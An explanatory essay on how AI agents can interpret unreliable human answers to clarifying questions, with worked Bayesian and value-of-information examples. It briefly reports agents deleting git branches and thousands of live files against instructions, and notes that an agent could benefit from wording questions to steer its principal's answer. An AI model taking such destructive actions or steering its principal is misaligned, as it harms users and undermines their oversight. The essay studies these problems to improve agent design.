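# Noisy, biased and steerable human answers to an AI agent's clarifying questions

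## What an agent learns when a person answers its question

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Agents are usually built around a large language model, and they can run code, edit files, send messages or buy things. An agent's principal is the person it acts for, who also answers its questions. Principals tend to give short instructions that leave things out. Someone who types "book a flight to London" has not mentioned a budget, a departure time or how many changes of plane they would accept. The agent can fill the gaps with its best guess, or it can ask the principal a clarifying question, before or during the task, to find out what they want.

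A person's reply is often good evidence of what they want. But haste, distraction or the agent's wording of the question can distort it. An agent that takes every reply at face value will sometimes do the wrong thing while confident that it is right.

Agents already ask many questions. Anthropic studied 500,000 completed turns of its coding agent, Claude Code, and had its Claude model classify why the agent stopped. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer a choice between approaches, in 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and in 11% to get approval before acting. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These counts don't show whether the questions were good, and Anthropic acknowledges that some may have been unnecessary.

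Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes a case in which an agent deleted remote git branches (lines of work in a shared code repository) because it misinterpreted an instruction. A question might well have prevented that. Some failures have other causes. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, although the developer had told it to leave the originals alone. It reached them by following folders that were really pointers to somewhere else. The instruction was clear but the execution failed, so a better answer about the developer's wishes would have changed nothing.

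### The reply as evidence

Suppose a principal tells an agent to "clear out the old project folder". This could mean "delete the files" or "get them out of my way, but keep them". The intent, $\theta$, is what the principal wants in this case. The agent does not observe $\theta$ directly, so it forms a belief from the instruction and whatever else it knows. This belief assigns a probability $b(\theta)$ to each possible intent. Suppose it assigns 0.8 to "wants the files deleted" and 0.2 to "wants the files kept".

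To learn anything from a reply, the agent also needs a response model. This is its assumption about how likely each reply $y$ is, given the intent and the question $q$, written $p(y \mid \theta, q)$. Bayes' rule combines the two into a new belief:

$$b_y(\theta) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta, q)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(y \mid \theta', q)\, b(\theta')}$$

The numerator multiplies the old probability of each intent by how likely the reply would be given that intent. The denominator rescales the results so they add up to 1.

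How much an answer changes the agent's belief depends on the response model. Suppose the principal wants the files either deleted or kept, and the agent starts with odds of 4 to 1 for deletion, a probability of 0.8. It asks "Do you want the files deleted?" and the principal says yes. If the response model is one where people who want deletion always say yes and people who want the files kept always say no, the probability that the principal wants deletion rises to 1. If a yes is only twice as likely from someone who wants deletion as from someone who doesn't, the odds double to 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.89. If both kinds of people are equally likely to say yes, the probability stays at 0.8, however emphatic the yes is.

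Language-model agents tend to build their response model by simulating the principal. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a system in which the model takes each hypothesis about what the user means, plays a user who means that, and predicts that user's reply to a candidate question. One of its prompts specifies a "brilliant laconic user" who answers only from the intended context and intent, so the response model represents a principal who understands every question and makes no mistakes.

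Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, also have a language model predict the reply for each possible intent. Instead of updating with Bayes' rule, they show the model the question with a hypothetical answer and ask it for new probabilities. This lets the model use the meaning of an answer as well as its category. But the new probabilities need not agree with the replies the model predicted, so the agent may change its probabilities more after a yes than those predictions justify.

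### What a reliable answer is worth

Whether the agent should ask depends on what it would do with the answer. In the folder example, it can either delete the files or archive them, which moves them out of the way but keeps them. The scores below are in arbitrary points.

| Action | Principal wants files deleted (0.8) | Principal wants files kept (0.2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −90 | −10 |
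| Archive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected score of deleting is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-90) = -10$. So without asking, the agent archives and scores 0, even though the principal probably wants the files gone. Deleting has a higher expected score than archiving only when $10p - 90(1-p)$ is positive, which requires the agent's belief $p$ that the principal wants deletion to be above 0.9. The yes that raised the belief to 0.89 would not have been enough to make the agent delete.

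Now suppose the agent asks first and the answer is perfectly reliable. With probability 0.8 it hears yes, deletes and scores 10. With probability 0.2 it hears no, archives and scores 0. The average score is 8, compared with 0 for acting without asking, so the answer is worth 8 points. We subtract 1 point because asking takes up some of the principal's time and patience. The net gain is 7, so the agent should ask.

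The general version of this sum is the value of information: how much better the agent expects to do by hearing the reply before it acts, before the cost of asking comes off. Write $U(\theta, a)$ for the score of action $a$ when the intent is $\theta$. The best the agent can expect under belief $b$ is

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

and the value of asking question $q$ is

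$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

where $p(y \mid q, b)$ is how likely the agent thinks reply $y$ is, averaged over the intents it considers possible. For each reply, the agent works out its new belief and the best action under it. It averages the resulting scores and subtracts what it could have had by acting at once. If $\mathrm{VoI}(q)$ exceeds the cost $c$ of the question, asking pays.

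Raiffa and Schlaifer developed this idea in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) for decision makers who can pay for an experiment or a sample before they commit themselves. They called the information's expected value before costs the expected value of sample information, and its expected value after costs the expected net gain of sampling. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) used the same reasoning to calculate what a construction company should pay to learn the lowest rival bid before bidding for a contract. Dong and colleagues apply the method to language-model agents, treating the question as the experiment and the principal's reply as its result.

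Raiffa and Schlaifer also break the value of perfect information down by the true state of affairs. In the folder example, if the principal wants the files deleted, learning so is worth 10, because the agent deletes where it would have archived. If the principal wants them kept, learning so is worth nothing, because the agent was going to archive anyway. The average, $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0$, is again 8. All of the question's value comes from the cases where the principal says yes and the agent can delete the files, since the agent's caution already keeps it from deleting files the principal wants kept.

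Their formulas also imply that 8 is the most any source of information about the intent can be worth, because that is the value of a source that is always right. An answer that may be wrong is generally worth less.

A reply can also shift the agent's belief and still be worth nothing. Suppose the agent asks whether the project has finished, and a yes would raise its belief in deletion to 0.85 while a no would lower it to 0.7. It archives in both cases, so the question takes up the principal's time without changing what the agent does. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) state in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of agents that take the initiative, that an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the agent's belief, what the agent has authority to do, or the value of its later actions.

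A yes to "Shall I delete it?" is evidence of what the principal wants, and it may also be permission. Tang and colleagues separate the two by keeping a record of permissions that only verified consent or withdrawal can change. An agent can therefore have permission to delete a folder and still have good reason to doubt that its principal wants it deleted.

Dong and colleagues compared calculating the value of information with simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's reported confidence is high enough. A confidence rule does not account for the stakes. In one test, the agent had to identify either an animal, for 1 point, or a disease, for 10, with the same penalty per question. The agent that calculated the value of information kept asking about the disease for several rounds after the confidence rule had stopped. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned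 alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

The agent did worse when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.2 per question, it scored −0.96, whereas an agent that never asked would have scored 0. The most likely explanation is that the agent overestimated the value of its questions. It computes that value from its own beliefs and its own forecasts of the replies, and if those are too optimistic, it will ask questions whose benefit is smaller than the penalty.

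### Five ways a reply can fail to reveal the intent

The 8 points in the folder example depend on the reply always matching the principal's intent. Real replies can fail to match it because of random error or bias, because the principal gives no real answer, or because the question produced the answer or changed what the principal wants.

The simplest case is random error, or noise, which has no consistent direction. Someone ordering coffee on a phone may tap oat milk instead of whole milk, or the reverse, because the buttons are next to each other. A principal with two old project folders may think of the wrong one and say "delete" or "keep" by mistake.

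Bias, unlike noise, pushes answers in a consistent direction. When a hairdresser holds up a mirror and asks whether the back looks all right, nearly everyone says yes, including people who dislike the cut. People seem to answer coding agents the same way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the prompts in which Claude Code asks for permission to run a command. That figure is weak evidence of this bias by itself, because most of the commands are probably harmless and should be approved.

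Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study that Anthropic commissioned, which showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check. Still, the decline over a session suggests that testers stopped reading the prompts. People don't approve every kind of request this readily, and users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

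Sometimes a person doesn't really answer the agent's question. A principal may tell the agent to do whatever makes sense, ignore the question, or answer a different one. These non-answers are easy to recognise, but others look like answers. For example, someone who has no preference between two nearly identical whites for a wall may pick one just to end the conversation. An agent that updates its beliefs on that choice will infer a preference the person doesn't have.

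The wording of a question can also change a person's answer without changing what they want. When a waiter asks "Still or sparkling?", a diner who would have been happy with tap water says "still", because most people don't think to ask for an option they weren't offered. The diner might have asked for tap water if the waiter had said "What would you like to drink?" An agent that tells its principal "I'll delete the old folder to free up space, all right?" similarly leaves out other ways to free up space.

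The fifth failure occurs when a question creates the preference it asks about. Suppose a guest has finished dinner and wants nothing more until the host offers plum tart fresh from the oven. The guest's "yes, please" is sincere and accurate, but the wish is new, so the answer reveals nothing about what the guest wanted a minute earlier. Similarly, the principal with the old folder might have been content to lose it until the agent asked, "Are you sure you'll never want to look back at this?"

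Leading and preference-changing questions differ from the other failures because the agent causes them. Accidental taps, a habit of agreeing and a lack of any opinion come from the principal. The agent can estimate how common they are, include them in its response model, and use Bayes' rule to discount the reply. When a question's wording produces the answer, the agent chose that wording and could have collected its evidence under different conditions. It may even benefit from choosing a bad wording, if one reply gives it a higher score than another.

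Bias and steering can overlap. A principal who says yes to everything is biased whatever the agent does, but the agent's choice of which action to propose determines whether that yes means "delete" or "keep".

When the question changes the person's intent, a better response model is not enough, because the quantity the agent is trying to estimate has changed. The value-of-information formula compares the agent's prospects before and after the reply and assumes that $\theta$ stays the same throughout. Much of the work on clarification makes the same assumption. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains an agent to question users before a long research task, models the intent as hidden from the agent and fixed for the whole dialogue, which rules out cases like the plum tart, where the question changes the intent.

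Tang and colleagues treat the user's goals and preferences as part of a state that the agent's actions can alter, which allows for the possibility that they change. Tests have also begun to relax the assumption that they stay fixed. The benchmark in *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) includes unannounced shifts in what the user wants. An agent that meets such a shift has to work out whether the earlier answer was wrong or the user has since changed their mind, and the user's reply may be worded identically in both cases.

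## Modelling how a person's reply can be wrong

An agent can discount a doubtful reply only if its response model includes how often replies go wrong, and in which direction. The simplest response model is the noiseless one, in which people always choose the option they value most. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019), a paper on recommender systems, describes both this model and a noisy alternative. Models that allow for mistakes are more realistic, but the agent has to estimate more quantities to use them.

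### Error rates and missing replies

The smallest addition is a single error rate. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, assume that a person answers wrongly with probability $\rho$, whatever the question. For "Do you want the files deleted?" this means

$$p(\text{yes} \mid \text{wants deletion}) = 1-\rho, \qquad p(\text{yes} \mid \text{wants files kept}) = \rho$$

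A yes multiplies the odds in favour of deletion by $(1-\rho)/\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.1, that factor is 9, and a yes raises the odds in the folder example from 4:1 to 36:1, a probability of 0.97. A no divides the original odds by 9, which gives a probability of 0.31.

A single error probability is convenient for testing. *IncVNM* (2026) compared recommender methods at response-error probabilities of 0, 0.3 and 0.5, and every method that learned from feedback did worse with errors than without. But a constant rate treats all questions as equally hard. People surely make more mistakes when choosing between two similar flats than when deciding whether to throw away their wedding photos.

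People also fail to answer. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, modelled a robot that asks office workers where it is. Each worker has an availability $\alpha$, the probability of replying at all, and an accuracy $\eta$, the probability that a reply is correct:

$$p(\text{no reply}) = 1-\alpha, \qquad p(\text{correct}) = \alpha\eta, \qquad p(\text{wrong}) = \alpha(1-\eta)$$

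If availability is 0.7 and accuracy is 0.9, the robot gets no answer 30% of the time, a correct answer 63% of the time and a wrong answer 7% of the time.

An agent can learn from silence when people's likelihood of replying depends on the true answer. In the robot's case, availability differs between offices, so a lost robot that hears nothing has some reason to think it is outside an empty one. Similarly, a principal who wants the files kept may answer "Shall I delete these?" faster than one who doesn't care about them, and an agent that uses one availability figure for everybody would miss this. Rosenthal and colleagues also penalize the robot for a question only when somebody answers, because they assume that an unanswered question bothered nobody. That assumption is more plausible for an empty office than for a principal who reads a notification and ignores it.

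Neither model allows for a habit of saying yes, which requires a separate rate for each of the two mistakes. Suppose 30% of principals who want the files kept say yes to deletion anyway, because they are hurrying through a list of prompts, and 5% of those who want deletion say no. A yes multiplies the odds of deletion by $0.95/0.30$, or about 3.2, which raises its probability from 0.8 to 0.93. A no multiplies the odds by $0.05/0.70$, or 1/14, which lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.22. The no is stronger evidence because people who lean towards yes rarely say no by mistake. The drawbacks are that the agent has two rates to estimate and that they don't carry over to "Shall I keep them?", where a habitual yes means keeping the files.

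### Noisily rational choice

The Boltzmann model lets the error rate depend on how much is at stake. It treats people as noisily rational, which means that they usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close. If $U(i)$ is the utility of option $i$, meaning how much the person values it, the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\beta U(i)}}{e^{\beta U(i)} + e^{\beta U(j)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(U(i)-U(j))}}$$

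The parameter $\beta$ measures reliability. At $\beta = 0$ people choose at random. If one option is better by 1 point, they choose it $1/(1+e^{-1})$ or 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$, and $1/(1+e^{-3})$ or 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$. Only the product of $\beta$ and the gap matters, so someone with a $\beta$ of 1 also chooses the better option 95% of the time when the gap is 3 points. Interpreting a value of $\beta$ therefore requires knowing the scale of the scores. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) uses the model for a robot that asks people to choose between two possible actions, with $\beta$ set by hand to suit the size of the rewards.

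*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) calls this the dominant model for safety training of language models on human preferences. The paper attributes the model's success to its link between how close the options are in value and how often people choose wrongly. That link makes sense for errors of judgement, such as misjudging which of two similar flats is nicer, but much less sense for errors of attention.

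In the folder example, the gap between the two actions is 10 points for a principal who wants the files deleted and 90 for one who wants them kept. At $\beta = 0.1$, the model predicts that the first principal answers correctly 73% of the time and that the second wrongly says yes about once in 8,000 times. A yes therefore makes the agent almost certain that the principal wants the files deleted. But someone who isn't reading the question doesn't become more careful because the files are valuable. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

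One fix is to assume that a few principals say yes without reading and that the rest follow the Boltzmann model. If 5% say yes without reading, a yes multiplies the odds that the principal wants deletion by about 15, compared with nearly 6,000 under the pure Boltzmann model. The table shows the agent's belief that the principal wants deletion under each set of assumptions, starting from 0.8.

| Response model | Belief after a yes | Belief after a no |
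|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate of 10% | 0.973 | 0.308 |
| 30% wrongly say yes, 5% wrongly say no | 0.927 | 0.222 |
| Boltzmann, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.99996 | 0.518 |
| Boltzmann, $\beta = 0.1$, with 5% saying yes unread | 0.983 | 0.518 |

Language-model agents often have no explicit $\rho$ or $\beta$. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* asks a language model to score how well each possible intent fits the conversation. It avoids the model's raw text probabilities because typos and message length can shift them. The score still contains an assumption about how often people misspeak, but a developer can't inspect or adjust it directly.

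### From oracles to fallible helpers

Robotics researchers had to put such models into a planner, because a robot has to decide when to stop and ask as well as how to interpret the answer. They used the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical description of an agent acting in a situation it can't fully see. A POMDP lists the possible states of the world, the agent's actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, the rewards, and the probability of each observation in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The agent can't see the state directly, so it acts on its belief about it.

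*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) illustrates this with a standard puzzle. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Opening the treasure's door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening deducts 1 point and gives the right location 85% of the time. After listening once, the agent would lose 6.5 points on average by opening the door more likely to hide the treasure. After two observations that agree, it is 97% sure where the treasure is and would gain 6.7 points on average by opening that door, so it should listen at least twice. With clarifying questions, the person's intent corresponds to the tiger's location, asking corresponds to listening, and the response model gives the probability that a reply is right, which is 85% in the puzzle.

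Early models assumed that the person always answered correctly. In *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2007) gave the agent an oracle, which could be a human or a very accurate sensor. The oracle was available everywhere and revealed the exact state for a fixed penalty, so the agent only had to decide whether asking was worth the penalty.

Office workers are often out, busy or mistaken. In *Modeling humans as observation providers using POMDPs* (2011), Rosenthal and Veloso replaced the oracle with a Human Observation Provider, whose answers are probabilistic. Rosenthal and colleagues then gave each person a location, a cost of asking, an availability and an accuracy. They tested the idea on a map of a 37-office part of their building, using availability data from a survey of the occupants. The robot planned a longer route than necessary,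 past offices where someone was more likely to be in.

These robots could ask only about their own location. In *HARPS*, Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to a drone that searched for a moving target and could ask a remote operator various questions about the target's position and movements. The drone treated the operator as an imperfect sensor, and in a study with human operators it caught the target about twice as often with their help as it did alone. A drone can check the operator's reports against its own camera, but an agent asking about intent usually has less to check an answer against, because the principal is the main source of evidence about what the principal wants.

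### Choosing whom to ask

Sometimes more than one person can answer. If the old project folder belongs to a team, the project lead may know exactly what should happen to it but be hard to reach, while a colleague may reply at once from a vaguer memory. Freedman and colleagues study the choice of whom to ask, which they call active teacher selection. Their "teachers" are people or tests that compare options for the agent, each with a $\beta$ and a penalty for being asked. The agent plans ahead to decide, at every step, whether to act or ask a teacher for a comparison.

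In one simulation, an agent recommended conferences to a student and could ask three professors which types of paper were more relevant. One professor answered at random, one almost at random, and one almost perfectly. An agent that chose which professor to ask learned the student's needs much more accurately than one that could decide only when to ask and was assigned a professor at random. The second agent typically failed to find the best conference.

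*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that the most reliable teacher isn't always the most informative, because mistakes can reveal how much better one option is than another. A perfectly reliable teacher always chooses the better option, whether it is better by 0.5 points or by 2. A teacher with a $\beta$ of 1 chooses it 62% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 88% of the time when it is 2, so the frequency of mistakes indicates the size of the gap. In a simulation with 21 teachers, the best strategy was to ask reliable teachers first, to learn which option was better, and then less reliable ones, to learn by how much.

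This result depends on the Boltzmann model being true. If people make mistakes because they aren't paying attention, the frequency of their mistakes is not evidence about the gap. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out systematic biases and that they assumed each teacher's $\beta$ was known. Both papers also assume that all teachers want the same thing. A colleague who says "keep it" because they need the files themselves is expressing their own wish, rather than giving a noisy report of the project lead's.

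### Errors that several answers share

Most response models assume that errors in a person's answers are independent given the person's intent. This assumption can make an agent far too confident. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* states it explicitly, and Myers and colleagues rely on it when they multiply the probabilities of successive replies together.

Suppose the agent asks about the folder three times in slightly different words and hears yes each time. If each reply has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, each yes multiplies the odds by 9, raising them from 4 to 1 to about 2,900 to 1. Now suppose the principal has a 10% chance of picturing the wrong folder, and then answers wrongly every time. Any single reply is still wrong 10% of the time, so the first yes raises the odds to 36 to 1. But the odds stay there after the second and third yes, because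 a principal picturing the wrong folder would have given those answers too. An agent that assumed independence would underestimate its risk of deleting files the principal wants by a factor of almost 80.

Rosenthal and colleagues draw the same distinction between people and sensors. A robot can average out a sensor's noise by reading it repeatedly, but in their model asking the same person again produces no new observation. Asking a second person helps only if their mistakes have different causes from the first person's. Two colleagues who read the same out-of-date file list, or the same misleadingly worded question, will tend to be wrong together.

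Tests of language models differ in which of these problems they pose. In *AMIGO* (2026), a model narrows down a set of images by asking questions. The test reverses one randomly chosen yes or no answer in each dialogue and leaves the earlier dialogue unchanged. The best model, Gemma4-31B, recovered in 59.1% of cases on average, although the other answers gave it evidence against the reversed one. *Beyond Oracle Communication* warns that testing communication faults one at a time can make agents look more robust than they are, because an agent recovers as soon as it resolves that one fault.

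*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) gives each simulated user a personality that affects the whole conversation. Both models tested did best with cooperative users. Llama 4 Maverick's average reward was 0.53 with vague users and 0.49 with contradictory ones. Contradictions are a visible sign of trouble, but a user who is consistently wrong looks the same as one who is consistently right.

### Estimating the error rates

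An agent can get its error rates in three main ways, and each misses something.

An agent can estimate a person's error rate by asking the same question twice and counting how often the answers differ. If errors are independent and occur at rate $\rho$, two answers disagree with probability $2\rho(1-\rho)$, so disagreement in 18% of pairs implies an error rate of 10%. Freedman and colleagues report that the people whose preferences train language models disagree with each other 23% to 37% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and all errors were independent, each person would be wrong roughly 13% to 25% of the time. Some of that disagreement probably reflects real differences in taste, though. When the same person answers twice, the method also misses any error they repeat, for example because they remember their first answer.

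The same approach gives an estimate of $\beta$. If a person picks the worse of two options with frequency $P$, then

$$\beta \times \text{gap} = \ln\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right)$$

If someone picks the worse option 27% of the time, $\beta$ times the gap between the options is about 1. That could mean a $\beta$ of 1 and a gap of 1 point, or a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a gap of 10. Freedman and colleagues therefore give several teachers the same comparison, which puts all the estimates on one scale even when the gap is unknown. This worked well in their simulation, where the Boltzmann model generated the answers.

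Questions with known answers reveal errors that people repeat. Anthropic's dangerous command was such a question, since every tester should have refused it. Even if those testers had approved every safe command, they would have been only 1.16 times as likely to approve a safe command as the dangerous one. Freedman and colleagues similarly use published accuracy figures to compare COVID-19 tests, and get a $\beta$ of 0.36 for a symptom survey and 2.54 for a laboratory PCR test.

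Such questions use up the principal's patience, and one person can't answer many of them. If a principal gets one out of ten wrong, the 95% confidence interval for their error rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. A sensible agent would start from rates measured across many users and adjust them slowly. It also needs known cases of both safe and dangerous commands, because a test with only dangerous commands can't show how often people refuse safe ones. Questions of taste may have no known answer, and if someone has no settled preference, there is no true answer to compare their reply with.

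Later corrections can reveal wrong replies without the agent asking another question. If the principal says yes to deleting a folder and a week later asks where the files went, the yes was probably a mistake. But people correct only what they notice. A principal who wrongly said no still has an archived folder and may never mention it, so corrections undercount that error. Corrections can also be wrong. The system in *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) checks a user's factual correction against the world before learning from it. An agent can check "that folder is empty" by looking inside, but it can't check "I never wanted it deleted" in the same way, and the principal may have changed their mind.

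An agent can also try to learn the rates without knowing the true answers, by comparing replies with its own beliefs. Rosenthal and colleagues did this with a robot that was unsure where it was. After thousands of simulated runs, it estimated two people's availability at 67% and 41% (the true figures were 70% and 40%). But they warn that the method may not settle on the right values. When nobody replies, the robot lowers its availability estimates for everyone it might have been asking, so its estimate for a person who always answers can fall because of someone who never does. An agent with a strong prior belief can make a similar mistake about its principal. If it is already fairly sure that the principal wants deletion, it will attribute an honest "no" partly to carelessness and put less trust in the next "no".

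A habit of saying yes is especially hard to detect. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests the principal really approves of, $f$ the rate of wrongly saying yes and $m$ the rate of wrongly saying no. The agent sees only the overall share of yeses:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f$$

An approval rate of 97% could come from a principal who approves of 97% of requests and never answers wrongly, or from one who approves of half of them and says yes to 94% of the rest. Collecting more replies makes the 97% estimate more precise but doesn't show which explanation is right. Repeating the question doesn't help either, because someone who says yes out of habit is as consistent as someone who means it. The agent needs other evidence, such as questions with known answers, later corrections, or a version of the question in which yes means "keep the files".

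### Weighing a reply or treating it as final

These models all allow some probability that the reply was wrong, but minimax-regret elicitation, in its basic form, does not. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, describe it as one of the two main frameworks for asking people about their preferences, alongside the Bayesian one. The agent lists the preferences the person might have, without assigning them probabilities, and after each reply removes those that contradict it. It then picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most that option could fall short of the best choice for that person.

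Before the agent asks about the folder, its worst-case regret is 90 points if it deletes and 10 if it archives, so it archives. The method's main attraction is that the agent can decide this without estimating how likely each intent is. After a yes, the agent rules out "wants the files kept" and deletes, with an apparent worst-case regret of zero. If the yes was a slip, the principal loses 90 points. A Bayesian agent that assumed a 10% error rate in replies would also delete, but it would still assign a 2.7% probability to the principal wanting the files, and it could reverse its decision if more evidence arrived before it acted.

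Escamocher and colleagues point out that if answers are treated as hard constraints, one wrong answer can exclude the person's true preferences and ruin the recommendation. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) compared a hard-constraint method with a Bayesian one on simulated people who sometimes answered wrongly. The hard-constraint method stopped after fewer questions, but its recommendations never scored above 0.94, where 1 is the best possible. From the sixth question onwards, the Bayesian method scored at least 0.95 in three quarters of cases.

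Bayesian methods require a prior belief and a lot of computation, which can make them too slow for live use. Escamocher and colleagues propose a compromise that needs no prior. For each possible set of preferences, their method counts how many of the person's replies would have to be mistakes. It keeps every set whose count is within a chosen margin of the lowest. With a 10% error rate, a wrong set that disagrees with the true set on ten questions will have 8 more mistakes than the true set on average, so it usually drops out, while a single mistaken reply doesn't eliminate the true set. That calculation again assumes independent errors. If the person had the wrong folder in mind throughout, a wrong set would have the lowest count.

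A Bayesian agent can have the same problem as the basic minimax-regret method if its designer sets the error rate to zero. After one yes, the agent assigns zero probability to the principal wanting the files kept, and Bayes' rule can never raise that probability, however many times the principal says no afterwards.

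## Calculating whether a doubtful answer is worth asking for

In the folder example, a perfectly reliable answer was worth 8 points because it let the agent delete the files whenever the principal wanted them gone. Now suppose that the answer is wrong with probability $e$, whichever outcome the principal wants, and that the agent deletes after a yes and archives after a no.

| Principal wants | Reply | Probability | Score | Contribution |
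|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files deleted | Yes | $0.8(1-e)$ | +10 | $8 - 8e$ |
| Files deleted | No | $0.8e$ | 0 | 0 |
| Files kept | Yes | $0.2e$ | −90 | $-18e$ |
| Files kept | No | $0.2(1-e)$ | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to $8 - 26e$. An error rate of 10% leaves 5.4 points, and 20% leaves 2.8. At $8/26$, or about 31%, nothing is left. Above that rate the agent does better to archive whatever the principal says, so the answer is worth $\max(0,\ 8-26e)$. Asking also costs 1 point, so it stops paying earlier, at $7/26$, or about 27%. (The formula holds for error rates up to one half. If the agent knew that an answer was always wrong, it could do the opposite and score 8 again.)

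An answer has no value once the error rate reaches 31%, because a yes then raises the agent's belief from 0.8 to only 0.9, and the agent needs a belief above 0.9 before it will delete. At 35%, a yes still raises the belief to 0.88, but the agent archives anyway. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) proves that, in general, information has value only if it sometimes moves the agent's belief outside the range in which its current choice is best. The further it moves the belief outside that range, the more it can be worth. In the folder example, each 0.01 of belief above 0.9 is worth 1 point. With a 10% error rate, the agent hears yes 74% of the time and its belief rises to 0.973, so deleting is then worth 7.3 points, or 5.4 averaged over all answers.

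When the stakes are higher, the agent needs a more reliable answer. If wrongly deleting the files carried a penalty of 900 points instead of 90, the answer would be worth $8 - 188e$, which reaches zero at an error rate of about 4%. An agent with a safe alternative can therefore have less reason to ask when the files are more valuable, because a yes may not be reliable enough to act on.

### Why a noisier answer is never worth more

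Suppose an agent receives answers that are wrong 10% of the time and reverses one in eight of them at random. The altered answers are wrong 20% of the time. An agent with the cleaner answers could always add this noise itself, so the cleaner answers must be worth at least as much as the noisier ones, whatever the decision. Statisticians call the noisier answer a garbling of the cleaner one, and the result dates back to David Blackwell's work in 1951.

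*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this result for a person and an AI assistant who each see part of the situation and want the same outcome. One arrangement of what they see is at least as good as another in every such game if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. So if neither of two answers is a garbling of the other, which one is better depends on the decision.

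One principal may be wrong 10% of the time in both directions, while another never says no by mistake but wrongly says yes to 30% of unwanted deletions. In the folder example, the first principal's answer is worth 5.4 points and the second's is worth 2.6. If a backup reduces the loss from wrongly deleting the files to 10 points, an agent that doesn't ask would delete and score 6 on average. Asking the first principal raises that to 7.0, while asking the second raises it to 7.4. The agent now deletes by default, so it benefits most from a no that it can rely on. A single accuracy figure for each principal wouldn't show that the more useful one depends on the size of the loss.

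### When people say yes too often

A habit of saying yes is especially dangerous when the agent doesn't know about it. Suppose principals who want the files deleted always say yes, and those who want them kept say yes anyway with probability $a$. An agent that does what it is told scores

$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times a \times 90 = 8 - 18a$$

The table compares an agent that believes every reply with one that knows $a$ and may ignore a yes, before the cost of asking.

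| Unwanted deletions that get a yes | Believes every reply | Knows the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 8 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 60% | −2.8 | 0 |
| 100% | −10 | 0 |

If principals approve 60% of unwanted deletions, the trusting agent expects to gain 8 points from asking but loses 2.8 on average. It would have scored 0 by archiving without asking. An agent that knew the approval rate would do that, because it would calculate that a yes raises its belief that the deletion is wanted only to 0.87. If principals approved 86% of unwanted deletions, the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, the trusting agent would lose about 7.5 points per question.

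An agent also loses points by trusting answers too little. If it assumes a 35% error rate in both directions, it never asks about the folder, and if the true rate is 10%, it forgoes 5.4 points each time. The most it can lose through distrust is the 8 points a perfect answer would have brought. It loses more, 10 points, if it completely trusts a principal who always says yes, because it then deletes every folder it asks about.

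### Why free information can still hurt

These losses seem to contradict a well-known theorem. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out I. J. Good's 1967 proof that an agent should never expect to do worse by receiving free information before it decides. Writing $U(a)$ for the score of action $a$ and $y$ for the reply, the proof is short:

$$\sum_y p(y)\max_a E[U(a)\mid y]\ \ge\ \max_a \sum_y p(y)\,E[U(a)\mid y]\ =\ \max_a E[U(a)]$$

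On the left, the agent chooses an action after each reply. In the middle, it has to pick one action for all replies, which can't be better, since an agent that chooses after each reply could pick that same action every time. The equality on the right means that choosing one action for all replies is worth the same as choosing without asking.

That equality holds because the agent's possible beliefs after the reply, weighted by how likely each reply is, average out to its belief beforehand. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) works through this step. The beliefs average out this way only if the response model the agent uses to interpret replies has the same probabilities as the process that generates them.

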